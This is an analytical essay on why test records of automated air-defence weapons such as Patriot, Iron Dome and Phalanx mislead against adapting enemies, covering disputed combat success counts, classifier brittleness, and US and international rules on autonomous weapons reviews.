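
Suppose a share q of all engagements is novel, and the weapon succeeds in a share a of the familiar ones and a share b of the novel ones. Its overall success rate is

(1 − q)a + qb.

Testers have measured a, the weapon's success rate in familiar engagements, but not b, its success rate in novel ones, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If a = 0.95 and the share of novel engagements, q, is 0.2, the familiar engagements contribute 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to the overall success rate. The novel ones add between 0 (if the weapon fails in all of them) and 0.2 (if it succeeds in all of them), so the overall rate can be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96. The width of that range is q, and measuring a more precisely would not narrow it.

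| Share of engagements that are novel | Overall success if all novel ones fail | Overall success if all novel ones succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.99 |

A commander who needs 90% success and knows nothing about b can rely on this weapon's test record only if at most about one in 19 engagements is novel.

A thousand more shots at the old targets would leave the lower end of the range at 0.76. If testers instead fired ten live shots at the new kind of target and eight succeeded, the 95% lower limit on b would be about 0.49, which would raise the lower end of the range to 0.86. But they can do this only if they know what the new target will be and have something that imitates it.

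The value of q is usually a guess as well, because it depends on the operational profile, and the enemy decides much of that in a war.

### An opponent who learns

An enemy who discovers a tactic that works will use it more often and try to improve it, which raises q and lowers b.

Suppose the weapon stops 95% of attacks that use old tactics and 50% of those that use a new one. If 20% of attacks use the new tactic, the weapon stops 86% overall. The attackers see which missiles get through, so they switch to using the new tactic in 80% of their attacks and refine it until the weapon stops only 20% of those. The overall rate falls to 35% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2), although nobody has altered the weapon. The 86% figure was accurate for the earlier attacks, but a commander who still relied on it would expect more than twice as many interceptions as the weapon now achieves.

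The defender can respond with an update. If the attacker brings in a new tactic every 60 days and the defender needs 12 days to counter it, roughly 20% of engagements (12/60) are novel. If the attacker changes tactics every 15 days, the share rises to 80%.

CEPA, an American policy institute, described a race of this kind in a commentary on the May 2021 fighting between Israel and militants in Gaza. The militants fired as many as 130 rockets in a single attack and used loitering munitions and rockets with very short flight times. Israel updated Iron Dome as it gathered information and moved batteries so that militants couldn't learn the interceptors' paths. CEPA considers such updates too slow for the most intense days of a conflict, but gives no figures for how long they took.

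### Patriot against the Scuds of 1991

The Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991 were faster than the Soviet missiles that engineers had adapted Patriot to stop. Iraq had doubled the Scud's range to about 600 kilometres by cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300 and lengthening the fuel tanks, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). The modified missile flew at 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second, compared with 1,600 to 1,800 for the Soviet missiles.

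When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage the faster missile. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, identified and made the necessary software changes in less than a week. The first batteries sent to the Gulf already had the new software. The engineers could update it so quickly because intelligence officials could tell them beforehand how fast the missile flew.

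Another change, which seems to have surprised everyone, was that the lengthened missile was less stable and typically broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Its warhead then spiralled down ahead of a stream of debris that acted as decoys, though Iraq had not intended this. In testimony to Congress, Postol (1992), a physicist at MIT, described an engagement in which a Patriot interceptor apparently homed in on a piece of fuel tank, probably in part because the warhead was harder to see on radar.

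The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that at least 45% of the 158 interceptors that crews launched went after debris or false targets. Israeli experts also found that the interceptor's fuse worked poorly at the high closing speeds involved. If an interceptor and its target approach each other at 3,000 metres per second, they cover 10 metres in about 3 milliseconds, so a fuse that triggers a few milliseconds late can put the whole burst behind the warhead.

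The Army changed the software twice more during the fighting, to intercept Scuds at higher altitudes and to reduce false targets. Nobody can say how much these changes helped, because nobody had reliable figures for performance before or after them.

### Who counted the Scuds

On 15 February 1991, President Bush announced at the Raytheon factory that made Patriot, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*). The Army's own estimate of Patriot's success rate then fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992.

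The Army's Patriot office scored the engagements with help from Raytheon, which the Army paid $520,000 for analysis. The office counted an engagement as a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead or pushed it outside the protected area. Much of the evidence was a lack of damage on the ground. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer spent 24 days looking for damage, always days or weeks after the impact, and covered about a third of the engagements. A photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

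Patriot's computer records were also unreliable evidence that a warhead had been destroyed. The computer recorded a probable kill when the interceptor exploded about where it expected the target to be, but the fuse could trigger at up to six times the maximum distance that gave a good chance of destroying the warhead. In several cases, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

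GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a later review of the Army's revised figures, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a Scud, in about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16%. GAO concluded that the data to determine Patriot's success rate did not exist, although people sometimes treat the 9% as that rate.

*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) instead used television footage to examine where each interceptor exploded relative to the Scud and whether a flash followed on the ground. The table compares the counts, using Sullivan's estimate of 44 engagements, about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel.

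| Who counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army, April 1992 | Warhead destroyed, diverted or reduced to a weak explosion | 26 of 44 |
| U.S. Army, high-confidence cases only | Warhead destroyed or disabled | About 11 of 44 |
| GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead | About 4 of 44 |
| Israeli officers, as an Israeli analyst told Congress | Warhead hit over Israel | 1 of about 16, with perhaps 2 more damaged |
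| Lewis and Postol | Warhead destroyed, judged from video | None confirmed in 27 to 29 |

These counts conflict even after allowing for their different definitions. The Army counted 26 successes, which leaves 18 failures. Lewis and Postol found at least 26 failures among the engagements on video alone, so the counts would differ even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement.

The argument then turned to whether television footage could support any conclusion. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that several experts thought it could not, although GAO did no technical review of the videos. Television cameras record 30 frames a second, while those on test ranges record 120 to 250. A Scud moves up to 70 metres between two television frames, but a Patriot has to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to destroy the warhead, so the footage can't distinguish a hit from a near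 miss.

But it can reveal a miss of several hundred metres, and Lewis and Postol found many of those. A large explosion on the ground is also good evidence that the warhead survived. Sullivan and his colleagues, a panel of physicists, examined the objections in detail and found most of them weak. Stein, an engineer at Raytheon, disputed the panel's findings with Kantelis and Zimmerman in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), a comment that had not gone through full peer review.

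Patriot probably destroyed few warheads, though nobody can give a trustworthy rate. Commanders had the only experience of using the weapon against ballistic missiles in combat, but they still couldn't give a value for b, partly because they had not attached data recorders to the American batteries. Sullivan and colleagues recommend treating combat as a continuation of testing and giving units technical staff whose only job is to collect combat data. They also advise against leaving the scoring to the programme office and the manufacturer.

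### Iron Dome's different rates

Israel claimed that Iron Dome stopped 87% of the rockets it engaged in November 2012. *How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?* (Shapir, 2013) reports that a study by Postol, the Israeli researcher Mordechai Shefer and an unnamed Raytheon engineer put the figure at 5%. Other critics' estimates range from below 10% to 40%.

As with Patriot, part of the dispute over Iron Dome is whether an explosion in the sky destroyed the warhead. The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor* notes that the available videos lack the detail to confirm it. Iron Dome's supporters point instead to insurance claims for property damage, which fell from 6.7 per rocket in the 2006 war with Hezbollah, before the system existed, to 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. This decline is consistent with a working defence, but the 2006 rockets came from a different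 armed group and fell on different towns, so the interceptors can't be credited with all of it.

The most useful estimate comes from Armstrong, who measured losses instead of explosions in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*. He found that interceptors and better civil defence reduced Israel's losses slightly in 2012 and substantially in 2014. He also thinks the official interception rate for 2012 may be too high, and it probably is. The critics' lowest figure, one rocket stopped in twenty, is implausible for the 2014 system, which would have had trouble making a substantial difference at that rate.

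The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* describes two Israeli military briefings in the same week that gave different success rates for Iron Dome in past conflicts. It also reports one injury for every 294 rockets in a short round of fighting, compared with one for every 12 in 2021. Interceptors, sirens and shelters all affect the number of injuries per rocket, so that figure doesn't directly measure how well any one of them worked.

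Iron Dome shows that an adapting opponent doesn't always win. In one round of fighting after 2014, militants claimed that firing large salvos had worked, but The National Interest reports that the interception rate fell only from 90% to 86%. Even so, the share of threatening rockets that got through to populated areas rose from 10% to 14%, a 40% increase.

### Russia's changed missiles

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified two ballistic missiles, the Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal, to dive steeply or manoeuvre near the end of their flight. The newspaper put Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles at 37% in August and 6% in September. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, confirmed that the missiles had become harder to stop. In *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, Tyshchenko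 (2025) quotes him as saying that Patriot "operates in automatic mode when engaging ballistic missiles" and has difficulty calculating where the interceptor should meet a target that swerves.

A missile that accelerates sideways at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, is about 6 metres off its predicted path after half a second, 25 after one second and 100 after two. The interceptor corrects its course as it flies, so it can cope with an early turn, but it has no time to respond to one near the end. The older Patriot interceptor has to explode within metres of the target, and the newer PAC-3 has to hit it.

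A steeper dive could sharpen those turns. *Iskander*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, explains that the force available for manoeuvre grows with air density and the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the force. But RUSI is rightly cautious about both the cause and the size of the fall in interceptions.

According to a list of strikes compiled by Petro Ivaniuk, a Ukrainian researcher, Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals from September 2022 to 24 October 2025, and Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24%. These figures include missiles aimed at places that none of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries could protect, so the rate depends as much on where the batteries stood as on how well they worked.

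| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The October rate is close to that of early 2025, before the reported fall, so the summer may have been the exception. A 37% average that includes September also fits poorly with a drop to 6% that month. A third count, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has 44% of ballistic missiles intercepted in August. The foundation's September report describes missile interception rates as little changed, but repeats the newspaper's account of the new flight paths.

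Ukraine made 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions in just six engagements and stopped no missiles in 36 of the 50 attacks, or 72%. If each missile had independently had a 37% chance of being stopped, that share would have been only 63% even if every attack had used a single missile, and 15% if every attack had used four. If those six engagements had brought no interceptions, the summer's interception rate would have been 8%. A month without such engagements could therefore look like a collapse in Ukraine's defenses even if Russia had changed nothing.

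There are other possible causes. Russia may have improved the six decoys that an Iskander can carry, though RUSI found no firm evidence of this beyond reports of a software update. Ukraine was also short of interceptors. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* suggests that crews who once fired two or three at each missile now had to fire one. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and misses are independent, the chance of stopping a missile falls from 75% with two interceptors, or 88% with three, to 50% with one. But the shortage already existed in August, when the interception rate was high.

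Ukraine's interceptions probably did become harder in late 2025, but the public figures can't show by how much or whether the new flight paths were responsible. Ihnat said the change "complicates" interception but doesn't make it impossible, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. Ukraine still stopped six of 11 ballistic missiles on 22 October and four of nine on 25 October.

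The same unevenness also makes planning harder for the attacker. A Russian planner who knows that about a quarter of missiles fail to arrive can't reliably compensate by firing a third more, because a defence may stop all of them or none. In Ukraine, Russia can try again the next night. RUSI points out that in a war with NATO, Russia would need to destroy certain targets early, and an unpredictable defence could leave it unsure of doing so.

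### Large raids and cluster warheads

A single interception rate for a mixed raid can hide a complete failure against one type of weapon. On 29 October 2025 Russia sent more than 700 drones and missiles at Ukraine, whose air force reported stopping 592 drones, 21 of 43 cruise missiles and none of the nine ballistic missiles. These figures give an overall rate of up to 88%. An attacker who saw these results and could afford more ballistic missiles would shift towards them, and the overall rate would fall even if the defence against drones remained as effective.

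According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Ukraine's interception rate against drones alone fell from 89% in July to 84% in August. The share getting through therefore rose from 11% to 16%, an increase of 45%.

Many of the missiles in Iran's attacks on Israel carried cluster munitions, which could scatter damage even after a hit. Suppose half the missiles carry cluster warheads and a defence hits 90% of each kind, but half its hits on the cluster missiles come after the bomblets have separated. Its interception rate is still 90%, but it has fully protected the people below from only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 68%, of the missiles. There is even less data for the Gulf, where DOT&E gave no interception rate for Patriot's defence of Al Udeid.

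### When old results carry over

Engineers often know something about b, the kill probability against novel targets, before testing the weapon against them. Suppose the kill probability against targets like those tested is a = 0.95, and engineers can show that it falls by no more than one percentage point for every extra 10 metres per second of target speed. If the novel targets fly 50 metres per second faster than those in the tests, b is at least 0.90. If the novel targets account for a fraction q = 0.2 of engagements, the overall success probability is then at least 0.94. With no information about b, engineers could guarantee only 0.76.

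Extrapolating from tests works when the change is small, engineers understand its effects, and no part of the system behaves differently beyond some limit. Patriot had such a limit in August 1990. The Iraqi missile was only about a quarter faster than the Soviet ones, but Patriot's software could not engage it. Extrapolating from flight physics would have suggested a modest loss of performance, when in fact Patriot would have intercepted none of the missiles. Engineers could find and move the limit because it was in software they could read.

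A target can also be familiar in one respect and new in another. In tests, the PAC-3 has hit targets that re-enter the atmosphere much faster than an Iskander, so the Iskander's speed probably doesn't explain Ukraine's difficulties with that interceptor. But those tests are weaker evidence of how the PAC-3 performs against a missile that swerves late or releases better decoys.

Physics is much less useful for predicting what an object will look like to a sensor. In 1991 the Patriot system could track a Scud's fuel tank very well, but that made matters worse when the warhead was not with the tank. How well a system follows one kind of radar echo doesn't show whether it can pick the right echo from several.

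Deception is the worst case for extrapolation, because the enemy searches for inputs that the weapon handles badly. Suppose a seeker is fooled by 1% of possible decoy designs. Testers who tried random decoys would report a 99% success rate. But an attacker who tries 300 different designs against a captured seeker has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then put that design on every missile. The seeker's success rate in the war could then be close to zero.

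Drones, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, decoys, fighters and airliners can appear in 63 combinations, and varying their numbers, directions and timing creates too many cases to test. A weapon that handles each of the six alone may still run short of radar time or confuse two tracks when several types arrive together. These problems won't always arise. Ballistic missiles are fairly easy to tell from drones by speed and height, and on some readings of the Ukrainian data the defence did better against larger salvos of Iskanders than against small ones.

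### When a trained classifier replaces written rules

The fixed rules in Patriot and Phalanx also fail in novel engagements. Using a trained classifier changes how easily people can tell that an engagement is novel.

An invented classifier that separates birds from drones by speed illustrates the problem. Its training data contain birds flying at about 15 metres per second and drones at about 35, and it has learned this formula for the probability that an object flying at speed v is a drone:

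1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(v − 25))).

The classifier gives an object moving at 15 metres per second a 0.7% probability of being a drone, and one moving at 35 a probability of 99.3%. It gives a light aircraft moving at 60 a probability above 99.99999%, although its training data contained no aircraft. This is higher than the probability for any drone in the training data, because the aircraft's speed is further from the birds' speeds.

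An engineer writing a rule by hand would probably also have set an upper limit, such as 45 metres per second, and sent anything faster to an operator as "unknown". Engineers can add a similar check to a classifier. This is easy when the classifier uses one measurement, but a classifier for camera images may use thousands, and nobody can write down sensible limits for all of them.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call this kind of weakness brittleness. A brittle model's performance drops rapidly outside its training data, and even changes a person would consider irrelevant can cause the drop. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a subtler failure. If developers train a model on many landscapes but repeatedly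 adjust it to do well in European field trials, it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training included them.

Their paper argues from scenarios and does not measure how far any weapon's accuracy falls. It gives good reasons to expect a low b in some new settings, but no value to put in the formula. They also contrast trained systems with older autonomous weapons, which they say behave predictably because the tracking functions are simple. In 1991, Patriots chased fuel tanks, which suggests that the older weapons are less predictable than the paper claims.

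Developers can roughly estimate b by changing how they test. Suppose they have 10,000 images from five regions. If they test on 2,000 chosen at random and train on the rest, every region in the test also appears in the training data, and the classifier might score 97%. If they instead train on four regions and test on the fifth, it might score only 80%. The second figure is a better estimate of accuracy in a sixth region, but not of accuracy against an enemy who paints or shapes a drone to deceive the classifier.

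Trained classifiers have advantages against novel targets. They can combine many weak cues that nobody would think to put in a rule, which might help separate a warhead from the debris around it. Developers can also retrain them as soon as they have enough examples of a new threat, without working out which rule to change.

However, retraining can make the classifier worse at what it already did well. Suppose a new version recognises 90% of drones of a new type, up from 40%, but mistakes one airliner in 10,000 for a threat, up from one in 100,000. Testers would notice the improvement within a few dozen trials. To rule out the increase in mistaken airliners, they would again need about 30,000 airliners classified without a mistake, and during a war they may have only days before the next attack. If every battery then receives the new version, they will all have the same fault.

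General Gainey wants drone defences that act without a human, and he expects to rely heavily on AI to tell threats apart. He also says that adversaries are building autonomy into their drones to evade American defences, so both sides may soon be changing their software in response to each other. But he considers it more important to add sensors, intelligence and people, Defense One reports. A second type of sensor can help with a target that no classifier has been trained on, because a drone disguised to look like a bird on camera may still have a drone's radar echo.

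## What policy and law require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to work against an enemy who adapts. It replaced a 2012 version and covers automatic defences such as Phalanx and Patriot as well as newer weapons.

### What the American directive demands

Under the directive, testing, training and doctrine have to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

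- function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures;
- complete each engagement within limits of time and area that match what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It defines failure broadly, including human error, software faults, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But minimising failures only means reducing wrong engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, and the directive gives no figure for that level either. An under secretary has to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

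Testers can check some of these demands much better than others.

| Demand | What testers can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Work against adversaries who adapt | Performance against countermeasures that testers know and can reproduce | Performance against a tactic that nobody has thought of |
| Stay within limits of time and area | Whether the gun stops when its period ends or the target leaves the zone | Whether the commander will choose sensible limits |
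| End the engagement or ask the operator | Whether the weapon does so when it detects a problem | Whether it will detect every problem |
| Allow "appropriate" human judgment | How quickly and accurately trained crews respond in trials | What counts as appropriate, or how a crew behaves after a month of quiet watches |
| Keep failures acceptably rare | An upper limit on the failure rate in the tested conditions | Which rate is acceptable |

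The third demand is a safeguard against novel engagements only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. Nothing prompted the frigate's gun to stop when it fired at the waves, and Patriot's computer at Dhahran received no indication that its clock was off. A trained classifier can also miss its own errors, as in the invented example of one that mistook a light aircraft for a drone.

The directive also requires testing after a weapon enters service. Testers must check that new software has not degraded critical safety features and examine any new operating state the software creates. DOT&E directs much of this work, and its staff has been much smaller since the cuts of 2025.

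The armed services must also monitor their weapons to notice when a change in the design or surroundings calls for more tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, three of whom didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample is small and some of the projects are not weapons, so the survey is weak evidence about air defence in particular.

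### The exemption for defensive weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires a new weapon to have approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before it enters service. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it, it is meant to target objects rather than people, and it provides local defence against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. The exemption covers the defence of sites with people in them and of ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board. A separate clause extends it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

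Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis fit this description when crews use them for defence. They still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, not its technology. If the Army replaced Patriot's fixed rules with a trained classifier and kept the battery in the same role, the new version would not need senior review. But a weapon that had already gone through senior review would need another if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures changed substantially. The reliance on purpose is the exemption's weakest point, because a new classifier can change which aircraft a battery fires at without changing what the battery is for.

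The supervision condition is also less demanding than it sounds. An operator must be able to intervene and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a rocket is fired at a tank from 100 metres away, nobody can stop Trophy's first burst, but the crew can switch the system off before the next. That may meet the condition if a single burst does little harm to bystanders. However, the exemption is meant for time-critical attacks, in which an operator has the least chance of correcting a mistake.

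Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2019 finding by researchers for Congress that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which the Pentagon introduced in 2012. A Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who headed the office responsible for the policy, told reporters it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

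The policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. The new version was still not public in late September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which is based on a Washington Post report.

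Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* links the directive's definitions to a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Whether such a safeguard would cover missile defence depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. A supervised Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous under the directive, but it is not "fully" autonomous if that means nobody can intervene.

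### Legal review and normal use

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of the treaty, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the directive requires legal reviews when the armed services buy or modify autonomous weapons.

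Lawyers usually take the duty to review a weapon to cover its normal or expected use, but not every possible misuse, such as a captain deliberately firing a ship's gun at a lifeboat. For an automated gun, normal use should include foreseeable errors, because the gun can fire at a wave in rough weather even when the crew uses it correctly. A review should therefore not assume that the gun tracks targets perfectly.

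The expected use of a weapon can change even when the weapon stays the same. Once the Army began running Patriot batteries for days instead of hours, any earlier judgement about how well the system worked needed to be reassessed.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, proposes that states reopen a weapon's review when a modification significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The GGE is a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states.

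A new type of target would normally meet that test. If a crew lowers the gun's minimum target speed from 200 to 30 metres per second so that it can fire at drones, the gun can also fire at helicopters and light aircraft. The earlier legal judgement then no longer covers it.

Software updates vary in how much legal review they need. An update that changes the colour of a symbol needs almost none, though even a display can mislead a crew. The February 1991 correction to Patriot's clock needed tests but little legal review, because it didn't change any rule about what to shoot at. A new classifier needs a new review because it changes which objects every firing rule applies to.

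The draft's main gap is that its proposed test may not apply when a navy moves an unmodified gun from the open ocean to a harbour, because nobody has developed or modified anything. The American directive lists a changed environment as a reason for new senior review, but only for weapons that needed such a review in the first place. For an exempt gun, a new environment may lead to more testing, which is not the same as a new legal judgement. A better rule would reopen the review whenever a fact the lawyers relied on stops being true, even if the weapon itself has not changed.

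### The same gun at sea and in a city

Whether a gun can be used lawfully in war depends partly on where it is used. The laws of war treat a shot fired in defence as an attack, so the usual rules for attacks apply. Besides distinction, these include proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions by doing what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and by calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

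In an empty ocean, a ship's gun can meet all of these requirements fairly easily, because there is almost nothing else to hit and shells that miss fall into the water.

If an army puts the gun beside a barracks in a city to stop mortar bombs and drones, distinction becomes harder, because a minimum target speed low enough to include drones also includes police helicopters. Proportionality depends on where the shells come down. In an invented example, each burst contains 300 shells, and those that miss are supposed to explode harmlessly in the air. If 2% fail to explode, about 6 live shells fall on the city. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of killing a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths is 3 per 100 bursts.

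Stopping a bomb that would hit a crowded barracks could justify the risk that firing poses to civilians, but the army has no comparable reason to fire at a bomb heading for an empty car park. If half of 100 bombs are heading for empty ground and the gun doesn't fire at them, the expected number of deaths falls from 3 to 1.5. Unlike the gun at sea, the gun in the city therefore needs software that predicts where each bomb will land. The law doesn't specify how much military advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths, so a commander has to judge each case on what is known beforehand.

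The law can require more precautions in the city because more are feasible there. If a mortar bomb is in the air for 30 seconds, soldiers may have time to sound a siren and approve the shot, while a captain whose gun opens fire 11 seconds before impact has almost no time. The army could also check helicopter flights against an air traffic list or use ammunition that is less likely to reach the ground intact.

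A lawyer could reasonably approve automatic fire for the ship but refuse it for the barracks, even though the two guns are mechanically identical. But the American directive exempts both from senior review on nearly the same terms, because one defends a crewed vessel and the other defends a site with personnel.

### Faster approvals and a proposed certificate

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants to approve counter-drone weapons faster. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, reprints the department's announcement of a memo from autumn 2026. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving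 the information they need. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The memo tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give a written reason for any refusal. This gives officials an incentive to approve an application even when they doubt whether old test data apply to a new place. Still, avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense when nothing important has changed, and drones can kill soldiers while an application waits. The ten-day period also does not shorten the tests themselves.

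ARI wants Congress to require more evidence earlier. Under its April 2026 proposal, a company could not win a contract until its AI system met standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. A standardized document would list the system's assessments, training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, which operators can do little to fix once a weapon is in the field.

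Such a certificate would help a lawyer or commander decide whether to trust a classifier over a port when it was trained over desert. But testers usually can't run a realistic operational test before the contract award, because the finished weapon doesn't exist yet. At that point, the certificate could describe what the developers know but could not establish how the weapon will perform with its eventual crew, radar and enemy. Someone would also have to update it after every significant software change.

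ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal draws on research, partly with drivers of automated cars, that suggests people need at least about three seconds to gain a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be excluded. That exclusion is hard to avoid, because a missile at 700 metres per second travels 3.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is more than the distance at which Phalanx opens fire.

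A five-second minimum would not give much protection in the slower cases either. According to ARI, the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the RAF inquiry put the Patriot crew's time at about a minute. On the RAF's figure, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired, because they had no information contradicting the symbol on their screen. ARI itself calls time necessary but insufficient.

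### Whether existing weapons set a precedent

Governments that oppose new rules argue that autonomy can be lawful and can even reduce harm. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial transcript of a meeting in September 2026, records Russia saying that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons have big advantages. Defensive weapons such as Iron Dome are probably the best evidence for this view, since an interceptor that destroys a rocket over open ground can save lives and may harm nobody.

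That evidence is about weapons that shoot at rockets and missiles, usually near something they are protecting. It gives little support for using a drone to search a town for soldiers, because the drone must distinguish between people who may look alike and can surrender. Even for defensive weapons, the case weakens quickly when many friendly aircraft are flying, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show.

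The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would preserve much of this distinction in law. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It wants to limit the others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and missiles, which are military no matter who uses them.

A Phalanx that fires only at anti-ship missiles would comply with the limit on targets. Automatic fire at small boats might not, because a fishing boat becomes a military objective only through its use. Cheap drones are harder to classify. A hobbyist's drone carrying a grenade is a legitimate target, but it is debatable whether it is military by nature, and a gun's sensors may not detect the grenade. Negotiators would have to settle how to classify such drones before the limit could work for drone defence. They would also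 have to decide how much uncertainty makes a weapon "unpredictable".

Campaigners mostly want similar rules. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. Its earlier acceptance of Iron Dome and Phalanx, which Bode and Watts dispute, suggests that many existing defences could remain legal under such a treaty.

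ARI rejects the precedent for a different reason. It considers the older weapons a poor guide to newer ones because engineers could trace the older weapons' failures. ARI is right about the software but overstates what the investigations established, since they left doubts about both Dhahran and the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. To explain an accident, investigators need a record of the program's inputs as well as a program they can read.

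### The talks in Geneva

The experts' December 2025 draft would cover most existing automatic defences. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, as crews do with Phalanx. But the draft allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could later exempt defensive weapons.

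The draft would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should make effects easier to anticipate by restricting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. These measures suit automatic defences quite well, since a captain can already set most of these limits from the console. Because the prohibition concerns effects, a crew would not have to foresee each shot if every possible shot was acceptable.

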